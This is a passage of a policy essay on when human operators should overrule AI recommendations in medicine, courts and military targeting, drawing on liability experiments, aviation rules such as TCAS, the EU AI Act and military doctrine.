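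Tacconelli and colleagues describe their American results as a replication. The four decisions ranked in the same order as before, but following the AI raised ratings by only 0.42 points, about a third as much as in the earlier study. Americans may have become less impressed by AI in the meantime, or the slight change in the question's wording may have mattered. Every average rating in the replication was above the midpoint of 4, which suggests that most participants could accept any of the four decisions as reasonable.

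The German doctors' ratings matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. The doctors judged their fictional colleague more leniently than the public did, but they too gave the lowest rating when that colleague departed from both the AI's advice and standard care.

In both experiments, the patient was always harmed. In practice, a doctor can avoid a lawsuit by preventing the injury, so a doctor with strong evidence that the AI is wrong should still reject its advice. Tobia and colleagues make the same point. The incentive to follow the AI is most dangerous when a doctor has moderate doubts and no time to resolve them.

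### Radiologists who disagree with the AI

A doctor who misses something that an AI found may be more likely to be blamed than one who worked without AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was used, 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

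Michael Bernstein, the lead researcher, calls this an "AI penalty" and thinks people tend to treat AI as magic. Some of the penalty is reasonable, though. A correct warning gives the radiologist a reason to look again, so missing a bleed after a warning may be more careless than missing one without it.

Jurors are also likely to overestimate how careless the radiologist was, because they see only the case that went wrong. Suppose that 80 of an AI's 100 alarms are false. A radiologist who dismisses 79 of the false ones and one of the real ones has judged 98 of the 100 correctly, but the trial will be about the one bleed he missed. Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong should help. In the experiment, when the AI and the radiologist had both missed the bleed, the share of participants siding with the patient fell from a half to a third once they knew how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan.

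The way the radiologist works can also change the verdict. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a follow-up with 282 participants. The study appeared in the journal Nature Health in March 2026, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. In the case they judged, the AI correctly flagged a bleed, the radiologist disagreed, and the patient suffered brain damage. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when he had looked once before and once after.

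The second radiologist missed the bleed twice, but he could show that he had formed his own opinion. An operator who records a judgment before seeing the system's score might be similarly protected from blame. Doing so may not improve her judgment, since most of Holbrook's participants also recorded theirs first and still gave in to the robot.

Doctors worry about such lawsuits. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, psychiatrists feared the legal risk of going against an AI recommendation, for example when a tool flags a patient as suicidal but the conversation with the patient suggests otherwise. The worry may fade with use. Radiologists in *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, an evaluation in Britain's National Health Service, were at first slightly wary of disagreeing with software that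 read chest X-rays. They soon became comfortable overriding it, partly because they could see the patient's history and earlier images, which the software didn't have.

### Judges and drone operators

People seem to assign blame differently when the operator is a judge. Researchers gave two national samples of Americans a scenario in which a judge gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. Respondents placed about 9% more blame on a judge who had followed an algorithm's recommendation of probation than on one who had decided alone, and about 6% more on one who had ignored its recommendation of jail. The difference between these two increases was too small to rule out chance, and in a third sample the algorithm made no clear difference to blame.

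Following the algorithm didn't protect this judge from blame. Some respondents seem to have thought he had given up his duty to decide for himself, and people may expect independent judgment more from a judge than from a cancer doctor choosing a dose. American judges are also immune from lawsuits over their rulings, so their main risk is public anger, especially before an election.

The military evidence is thinner. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three survey experiments on what Americans think of drone strikes that kill civilians by mistake. Respondents blamed the drone operator less as the machine became more autonomous. That is reassuring for someone who only supervises a machine, but the experiments did not measure blame for refusing a strike and letting an enemy escape. The public might still be furious with an officer who refused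 to strike an enemy commander who then attacked a town.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame, even though they may have had little control over it, while the technology and its makers keep their reputation. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

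One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve had an electrical signal to open, but when it went out, the operators thought the valve had closed. Emergency pumps started automatically, but other misleading readings suggested that the reactor had too much water. The operators therefore cut the flow back, and about half of the core melted.

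The operators at Three Mile Island overrode an automatic system that was right when they cut back the emergency water. A presidential commission named their actions as the main reason a minor fault became a serious accident, but it also criticised their training, their instructions and the control room. Eighteen months earlier, a valve had stuck open at a similar plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged it to warn its customers, but no warning reached Three Mile Island.

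The Ohio incident is the best evidence that the operators took too much of the blame. If other trained people make the same mistake in the same position, replacing the person won't solve the problem. But this test doesn't clear every operator. Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking. But the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She deserved some blame, but it is hard to see why she alone should have been prosecuted.

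People further from the accident may escape blame more easily than the operator. *Hiding Behind Machines* warns that operators could become scapegoats for technical failures, because people still focus on human responsibility even as human control declines. Its laboratory experiment suggests that someone who delegates a harmful decision to a machine can avoid punishment more easily than someone who delegates it to another person. In the military, a general who orders units to follow the software could escape punishment while the sergeant takes the blame.

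A British defence training card, *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, tries to share responsibility more widely. In its scenario, a commander launches an urgent strike on an AI recommendation based on flawed data about where civilians are. The card holds developers responsible for the system's accuracy and the armed forces for training, but says that commanders must remain "ultimately accountable". That is fair only if the commander had a real chance to notice the flaw. Trabucco and Larsen's *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (2025) recommends giving Danish commanders enough information about a system's training, testing and risks to meet the reasonable commander standard. A commander who ignores that information is easier to blame than one who never received it and can point to whoever withheld it.

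Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that refusing to use AI may also leave a commander with "dirty hands" if the AI could reasonably have reduced civilian harm. That seems right for a commander who refuses out of habit or to protect her career, but it is less fair to one who had good evidence that the system was wrong, even if the system turned out to be right.

### What Article 14 gives the operator

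The European Union's AI Act treats overruling a machine as a normal part of the operator's job. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, which include many used by courts, police forces, border agencies and employers. Their makers must design them so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly and stop them. That person must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names, and to "disregard, override or reverse" the output in any particular case. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to give overseers the necessary training, authority and support.

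These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the duties are unchanged but will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2, 2027. High-risk AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices, has until August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the delay only postponed the problem. Until the new dates, the Act won't guarantee operators a way to overrule most of these systems.

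Even after 2027, the article will give an operator only limited protection. It requires that she be able to override the system but does not cover how her employer may treat her afterwards. A border agency could install an override button, train its officers to use it and then deny promotion to those who press it often. An officer might cite Article 26 and argue that she had formal authority but no support. Courts have not yet decided whether that argument would succeed.

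The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a targeting officer cannot rely on it. Military law mostly deals with refusal by making disobedience a crime. Britain's Armed Forces Act 2006 allows up to ten years in prison for disobeying a lawful command. The American Uniform Code of Military Justice allows prison for wilfully disobeying a superior officer, and the death penalty in wartime. Neither offence applies unless a superior has ordered the operator to follow the system.

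### Would aviation's protected reporting work for refusals?

Aviation handles honest mistakes differently. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an air traffic controller's clearance and descended too early. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

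To encourage people to report such near misses, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send their reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. Someone who reports a violation within ten days can normally avoid a fine or the suspension of a licence. The protection has limits:

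- The violation must have been inadvertent, not deliberate.
- It must not involve a crime or an accident.
- It must not show that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA must not have found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

This model suits an analyst who approves a target, then realises she never checked the date of the images. If nobody has fired yet, she can report the slip and help others avoid it. Such reports might also have alerted more people that Maven apparently didn't flag stale records, though users expected it to. But the protection would need limits. Aviation's version doesn't cover accidents, and no military could promise immunity for war crimes.

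The model fits refusals badly. An operator refuses a recommendation deliberately, even if she honestly but mistakenly believed the building was a school, so a rule that protects only inadvertent violations wouldn't cover her. Removing her name wouldn't help either, because the commander she refused already knows who she is. And an operator who refused on moral grounds would have to report as an error a decision she still thinks was right.

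NASA's incident reporting system for pilots would also be hard to copy in the military because it relies on NASA's independence. NASA doesn't license pilots or decide their promotions, whereas the officer who receives a refusal often writes the operator's next appraisal. A military version would need an office outside that chain of command, with secure access to the intelligence behind each target so that it could tell a reasonable refusal from a careless one.

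Another aviation rule is a better model for refusals. American regulations make the captain the final authority on operating the aircraft. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the captain may break any flight rule as far as necessary to handle it, and must explain the decision in writing if the FAA asks. The rule covers deliberate acts and doesn't depend on anonymity, and the captain's decision is judged by the situation at the time.

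Armies can't copy that rule exactly. A captain usually shares the danger with the passengers, which is a good reason to trust the captain's judgment. An operator who refuses to fire may be safe in an operations centre while the troops who needed the strike are not. Some soldiers might also claim an honest doubt to avoid a dangerous or unpleasant task. An army could still require operators to explain a refusal promptly, have someone else review it, and punish only those who acted in bad faith or ignored obvious evidence, for example by never looking at the photographs. An officer who honestly mistook a headquarters for a school would be protected.

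## What should doctrine tell operators to do?

An army can protect operators who refuse for good reasons only if it has told them beforehand which reasons are good. The main American, British, Australian and NATO policies on military AI all require human judgment or responsibility in some form, but none gives operators a rule for rejecting a recommendation.

### What the current policies require

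The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" is deliberately vague. A 2018 government white paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, calls it "a flexible term" because no fixed level suits every case. This flexibility is sensible up to a point, since a missile-defence crew can't deliberate like a planner working weeks ahead, but an operator can't tell from the word how much checking to do.

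The directive is more specific about preparation. The armed services must train and certify operators, and the controls must include clear procedures for switching functions off. A weapon that can't finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended must stop or get more input from the operator. Unintended attacks have to fall to "acceptable levels" while the force still meets its objectives, so never firing isn't an acceptable way to prevent them. In effect, the directive accepts a trade-off between wrong strikes (W) and missed targets (M) without giving a ratio.

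The directive covers only weapon systems, so Rosen and Anderson-Samways think it leaves out decision-support software. However, its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons whose software identifies possible targets, points them out to an operator and ranks them. The directive therefore covers such software inside a missile launcher, but probably not the same software on a laptop in an operations centre.

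The provisions above come from the directive's 2023 text and may change. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the military to adopt AI faster, as Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a White House memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. The article argues that the new version should also cover AI that proposes courses of action to commanders.

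Also in June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the "appropriate levels" standard into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would require ways to intervene in or stop an attack, and records of the data and logic behind each target selection. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses. Those records would make refusals much easier to review, but the framework, as the article describes it, does not specify when an operator should refuse.

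Britain's policy comes closest to what an operator needs. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, explicitly covers decision-support tools. Where AI advises an operator, staff should identify other sources of information and where those came from. An expert should make additional checks when AI supports an important or risky decision. Both steps are only recommended, because JSP 936 uses "must" for anything compulsory and "should" for these. It does require organisations to create a culture in which people of any rank feel safe discussing problems with an AI system, and to stop using a system that behaves outside acceptable bounds.

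JSP 936 also answers the question the Australian commander asked at 02:47. British forces always apply Britain's legal and ethical framework to AI they use abroad, and a senior official must be satisfied that foreign-built AI meets British policy. A British commander in the same position would at least have known whose standard applied. The ministry was due to review the document by November 2026.

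NATO adopted six principles in 2021, and its revised strategy made putting them into practice a priority (NATO, 2024). The principles require "clear human responsibility" and the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show "unintended behaviour". The second requirement would cover software that starts labelling ambulances as tanks. It doesn't obviously cover the strike on Minab, where the software may have processed an old record just as its designers intended, or a system that accurately forecasts the results of shooting hostages.

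Under the Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), a named Accountable Officer answers for each AI capability, and nobody can transfer accountability to a technology. Its examples of these officers are people who manage, sponsor or design a capability, and a commander on the night shift doesn't seem to be one of them. But all officials remain accountable for their own contributions, so the commander has to answer for a decision without guidance from the policy on how to make it. The Cove's article ends by correctly reminding soldiers that "You can say no," but that reminder doesn't help them decide when to.

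### Why pilots must follow a collision alert

Civil aviation has a much clearer rule for TCAS, a highly reliable collision-avoidance system that airliners carry. TCAS exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and estimates how soon they will meet. If two aircraft are on course to collide, their TCAS units coordinate so that one tells its crew to climb and the other tells its crew to descend, usually 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest.

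On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian airliner carrying mostly children and a DHL cargo plane were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich was working alone, and maintenance had disabled some of his equipment. He noticed the danger less than a minute before the collision and told the Russian crew to descend. A few seconds later, the collision-avoidance system, TCAS, issued an instruction to the Russian crew to climb and to the cargo crew to descend. The Russian co-pilot pointed out the climb instruction, but a colleague replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who couldn't see the TCAS alerts, repeated his instruction. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

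German investigators listed the Russian crew's decision to keep descending as an immediate cause, but they also blamed incomplete and contradictory rules. The airliner's manual described controllers' instructions as one of the most important safeguards against a collision and TCAS as an additional one. The same conflict between a controller and TCAS had contributed to a near miss between two Japan Airlines jets in January 2001, which injured about 100 people.

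In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, clarified its procedures. Pilots must follow a TCAS instruction immediately, even if it contradicts a controller, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They may depart from it only if following it would endanger the aircraft. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or the ground take priority. Once a pilot reports the alert, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. Engineers later improved the software's ability to reverse its instructions when one crew goes the wrong way.

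The rule suits the task partly because a needless climb does so little harm. If it is a thousandth as bad as ignoring a real alert, the threshold formula gives 1/1,001, so a pilot should obey any alert with more than about a 0.1% chance of being real. Pilots should also obey because the other crew is relying on them to do so. At Überlingen, one crew followed the controller and the other followed the system, and everyone on both planes died. The controller's plan would probably have worked if the cargo plane had stayed level, and the system's plan would probably have worked if both crews had followed it.

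Recommendations to bomb buildings are very different from TCAS instructions because a mistaken strike is irreversible, an enemy may be trying to fool the system, and there is usually no second crew whose safety depends on immediate compliance. The closest military equivalent to TCAS is a missile warning that tells a pilot to turn and release decoys. Still, for any system, armies could do what regulators did for TCAS and decide before an emergency whose instruction takes priority.

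### Five rules and four cases

An army could give operators at least five rules. Four cases help show where each rule works. In each case, the system's score is high enough to justify acting if the operator knows nothing else.

1. The system recommends striking a barracks, but the screen shows that the newest image is seven years old.
2. The system recommends shooting ten hostages to end a siege, with an accurate forecast that this will save lives overall.
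3. The system recommends sending tanks into a town, which looks reckless. It has correctly worked out that the enemy's infantry have left.
4. An officer feels uneasy about a strike but can't say why, and nothing is in fact wrong.

In the first case, the operator should hold the strike and get a new image. She should refuse to shoot the hostages. She should go ahead with the tanks, ideally after asking a drone crew whether the infantry have gone. The uneasy officer should use whatever time is available to look for a reason, and go ahead if none turns up.

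| Rule | Old image | Hostages | Surprising plan | Hunch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse only what is manifestly unlawful | Strikes | Refuses | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Refuse whenever a reasonable commander would doubt | Holds | Refuses | Probably refuses | Unclear |
| Follow unless a listed exception applies | Holds, if the list covers old images | Refuses, if the list covers hostages | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
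| Require a second person above a set level of harm | Strikes, if the estimated harm is low | Depends on the second person | Second person may block it | Second person may help find a reason |
| Build control into the design, with no individual override | Strikes, unless the software checks dates | Software blocks it, if its designers banned it | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |

The manifest illegality rule gets three of the four cases right, but it fails in the old-image case, which involves the kind of error that probably killed the children in Minab. The rule is a reasonable minimum for a sergeant who receives only coordinates and a launch time, but a poor one for planners who could look at a new photograph.

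The second rule handles stale data well, because a reasonable commander would want to know why the newest available image was seven years old. But even a score of 0.94 leaves some doubt, and the rule doesn't specify how much doubt is too much. Reasonable experts also doubt good plans that look strange, as they doubted AlphaGo's move 37. The rule works better for judges, who have months to decide what was reasonable, than for an officer who has ninety seconds.

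Aviation's rule for TCAS is an example of the third kind. A list is quick to apply and easy to practise, and an exception can be useful even if most of the recommendations it catches are correct. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 recommendations rely on old images and that these include 40 of the 60 errors. Only 80% of those 200 are right, compared with 97.5% of the other 800. If a wrong strike is twenty times as bad as a missed target, the threshold for acting is about 95.2%, so the operator should hold all 200, without needing to know which 40 are wrong, and can go ahead with the rest. But a list fails in situations its writers didn't foresee.

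Armies usually plan to require a second person when the estimated civilian harm is high, but that estimate depends on how the target is labelled. If the database lists a school as a barracks, the estimate will be low and nobody will call the second person. A better trigger would use facts that don't depend on the label, such as the age of the images, whether the target is in a town, or the source of the recommendation. A second signature also shouldn't make a forbidden act permissible, and if the act is a crime, such as shooting hostages, both officers are guilty of it.

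Control by design is the most consistent of the five rules, and it doesn't depend on a tired person noticing a problem. It relies on protections like the check for inconsistent intelligence that Palantir added after Minab. But if the designers forget a check, no individual can supply it. The designers of the system in the second case might also have considered only the number of lives saved. The software would then recommend shooting hostages, and the operator would have no way to stop it.

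The list of exceptions seems the best starting point, supplemented by the other rules. Designers should build in the checks and prohibitions they can specify. The list should include acts that are forbidden whatever the forecast, and it needs one open-ended exception for information the system lacks, such as an interpreter's report of bicycles outside a building. Doctrine could require the operator to name the information, so that the exception doesn't cover hunches. In most cases, using this exception should lead to a check before anyone makes a final decision.

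"Follow unless" is also the wrong default when the score is below the threshold. For example, a score of 0.94 is too low if a wrong strike is twenty times as bad as a missed target. Operators should not strike such targets until evidence from outside the system raises the probability above the threshold. An army could therefore tell crews to follow missile warnings by default and tell planners to hold off by default on striking buildings in towns, even if the two systems were equally accurate.

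### What an operator needs in order to refuse

A good rule doesn't help an operator who can't act on it. Earlier evidence points to six practical conditions, each of which costs something:

| The operator needs | Finding | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Information independent of the system | Workers in Allegheny County caught some faulty scores using callers' accounts and county records | Drones and analysts that other missions also need |
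| Time | The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had only about a minute | Some real targets escape |
| Authority to stop the action | In one of Milgram's experiments, almost everyone stopped as soon as one of two experimenters said to stop | One mistaken officer can block a necessary strike |
| Someone to consult | Only 4 of Milgram's 40 participants went to the end after two fellow teachers refused | Another trained person on every shift |
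| Protection for refusing in good faith | Mock jurors tended to rate doctors as less reasonable when they rejected AI advice | Some careless or unwilling operators escape punishment |
| Practice | Training about specific errors cut the wrong instructions students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six | Training hours, and possibly more mistaken refusals |

These conditions work much better together. The analyst who noticed changes at the school in Minab in 2019 had independent information, but there was no strike to stop. A sergeant who has the authority to stop a launch but sees only coordinates can do little better than veto strikes at random. Adding a second crew member made no difference in Skitka's flight simulator, so the person the operator consults should have separate evidence and enough time to examine it.

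Independent information is probably the most valuable condition for planners who choose fixed targets, because it changes how many of their refusals are right. It is also expensive, since checking 1,000 sites could take 500 hours of staff time. Authority and protection cost much less, and an army could grant both by changing its rules. But commanders may resist them more strongly, because they would have to let a subordinate delay an attack they want.

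A crew defending against missiles can't have most of these conditions when it has to decide. But it can practice beforehand, and its commanders can use the preceding months to test the system and set its thresholds. If commanders can't provide the conditions before or during the decision, they shouldn't count the operator's approval as a safeguard.

### The Australian and CSET proposals

The Cove's article proposes five procedures for the ninety seconds and their aftermath. Its author says they are examples meant to provoke units into writing their own.

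The first is a call-and-response. The operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's name and a flag showing where the data came from, and the commander acknowledges each one before authorising the strike. This makes it harder to overlook a warning about the data. But three of the four items are the system's own output or its name, and crews may soon recite them without thinking. In Skitka's experiment, adding the word "Verify" to every instruction had no effect. Reading out the date of the newest image as well would take about two seconds, and it would have been more useful for a site like Minab.

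Under the second procedure, staff flag a target if the training data are suspect, for example because the source is unknown, a partner supplied the data or someone recently updated the model. The flag changes the paperwork and may trigger a review afterwards, but it doesn't stop the strike. It would also appear on every recommendation from the coalition partner's system, so it couldn't help the commander tell one building from another.

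The third procedure requires a second authority to approve any strike that exceeds a certain level of expected damage or civilian harm, or that a partner's system recommends. The partner-system trigger is the most useful because it works even when the harm estimate is wrong. The unit would also set a maximum delay and would need to specify what happens when it runs out, because if the strike then goes ahead by default, the second authority's approval is no longer required.

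The fourth procedure gives the legal officer five questions to ask. One is whether the target can be identified as lawful from evidence independent of the AI. Another is whether Australian rules authorise the strike, whatever the partner's standard. Asking that would have settled the issue on which the commander had to improvise. The last is what the commander would want to know with ten more seconds, which could help an officer put a hunch into words. Thirty seconds for legal advice allows six seconds per question, so staff would have to prepare most of the answers before the recommendation arrived.

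The fifth procedure is a review after each strike based on an AI recommendation, with a record of the model, its confidence, the checks and any flags. As described, it covers only strikes, so the unit doesn't learn whether a commander's refusal of a recommendation was sound. Extending the review to refusals would be an easy improvement.

The author also asks Australia's defence department to publish a table of standards for each targeting stage, tempo and AI role. This is a good idea because the right default differs so much between a missile warning and a planned strike. Two further proposals are a course for officers and a new legal review when someone updates or replaces the underlying model. The review would matter for a system like Maven, from which the Pentagon moved to remove Claude in 2026, because a score of 0.94 from the new model might not mean the same as it did from the old one.

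CSET's proposals mostly cover steps taken before a shift begins. Commanders would decide when, where and in what circumstances staff may use a system. They might allow it to find vehicles in open desert but not to classify buildings in a city. Operators involved in lethal operations would have to pass an examination, and units would need regular recertification. Each unit would have a responsible AI officer, who would keep records of the system's flaws and users' mistakes and report incidents to a higher authority.

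This would help with problems that nobody can fix in ninety seconds, such as a poorly calibrated score. The main difficulty is the AI officer's independence. An officer who belongs to the unit might hesitate to report a mistake by the commander who writes their appraisal, so a reporting line to someone outside the unit matters more than the title. Certification could also become outdated. If the model is updated after a unit passes in March, the unit may be using what is effectively a different system in April.

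### How to judge a refusal

Suppose one officer refuses a strike because an interpreter has reported dozens of bicycles outside the building, which turns out to be a headquarters. Another refuses without opening the file, and the building turns out to be a school. A superior who looks only at results will wrongly reprimand the first officer and praise the second, and other operators will learn the wrong lesson from both decisions.

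To judge the decision instead, the reviewer needs a record that the operator made before she knew the result. An audio recording might be all that is possible in ninety seconds, but she could complete a short form soon afterwards. It should cover:

- whether she objected to the facts, the law or the morality of the act
- what she knew that the system might not have known
- what she checked and whom she asked
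- what would have changed her mind

The reviewer should read this before learning what was in the building. Otherwise he is likely to rate the same decision as worse if it ended badly, which psychologists call outcome bias. Hiding the result may be impossible after a famous disaster, but most refusals get little publicity.

The standard for reviewing a refusal should depend on the kind of objection. If the operator doubted the facts, the reviewer can ask whether she had information from outside the system or a good reason to distrust the score. If she thought the act unlawful, he can ask whether her reading of the law was reasonable and whether she consulted the legal officer when there was time. If her objection was moral, he can ask whether she would still have refused if the facts were certain, and whether she would apply the same principle to her own side. The reviewer doesn't have to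 share her view to accept that she held it sincerely. An army may still reassign someone whose principles rule out much of the job, but it can do so without treating her as careless or disloyal.

Results do matter over many decisions. If an operator always gives plausible reasons but her refusals are right no more often than random ones, her reasons are probably not very good. The operator in the earlier example did far better than random, so a fair review would treat her as useful even though 47 of her 77 refusals were wrong.

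### Testing operators with planted errors

Real errors are rare and often stay hidden, so an organisation can learn faster by planting errors. At airports, software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags, and screeners soon learn whether they caught them. A military version should use exercises or replays of old cases, because a planted target in a live system might lead to a real strike, and an operator who expected tests might dismiss a real warning as a test.

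The tests should include all four cases above, so that they also count refusals of sound plans. Planted errors should be fairly rare, because people who know that half the recommendations are wrong will probably be more alert than on a normal shift.

A reviewer can catch more errors and still do worse overall. The operator in the earlier example caught half of the wrong recommendations and refused 5% of the right ones, for a total harm of 647M. Suppose a colleague catches 80% of the wrong ones but also refuses half of the right ones. On the same 1,000 recommendations, with the same weights, the colleague's total would be 710M. The colleague does better only if a wrong strike is more than about 23.5 times as bad as refusing a right recommendation. A testing office therefore can't rank the two until leaders have chosen the weights.

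Small tests also produce unreliable scores. An operator who catches 10 of 20 planted errors might have a true detection rate from about 27% to 73%. With 50 of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%. Few operators will have time for 100 planted errors, so the results may be better for comparing teams, displays or training courses than for deciding whom to promote.

Override records can also suggest that an operator is missing the system's errors. Suppose she accepts 1,000 recommendations in a row from a system that is right 94% of the time. If she were catching even one error in ten, she would have refused about six recommendations, and the chance of no refusals would be about 1 in 400. Her unit should find out whether she has time to read the files. It shouldn't set a quota for refusals, because she could meet it by refusing at random.

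Auditors can also compare operators who receive similar recommendations, much as Angelova and colleagues compared bail judges. This works best if the software assigns cases at random. An operator who refuses far more often than her colleagues may be careless, or she may be the only one who speaks the local language. The reasons on her form would help auditors tell which.

Finally, someone has to find out what was in the buildings that operators struck or spared. The unit could keep watching a random sample of the spared sites and investigate a random sample of the struck ones. If it investigates only the strikes that caused a scandal, it won't learn how often the other approvals were wrong. Watching spared sites would leave less surveillance for finding new targets. But a correct refusal is a kind of near miss, and the repository in the Senate's draft bill would be a natural place to record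 it so that other units can look for the same error by the AI system.
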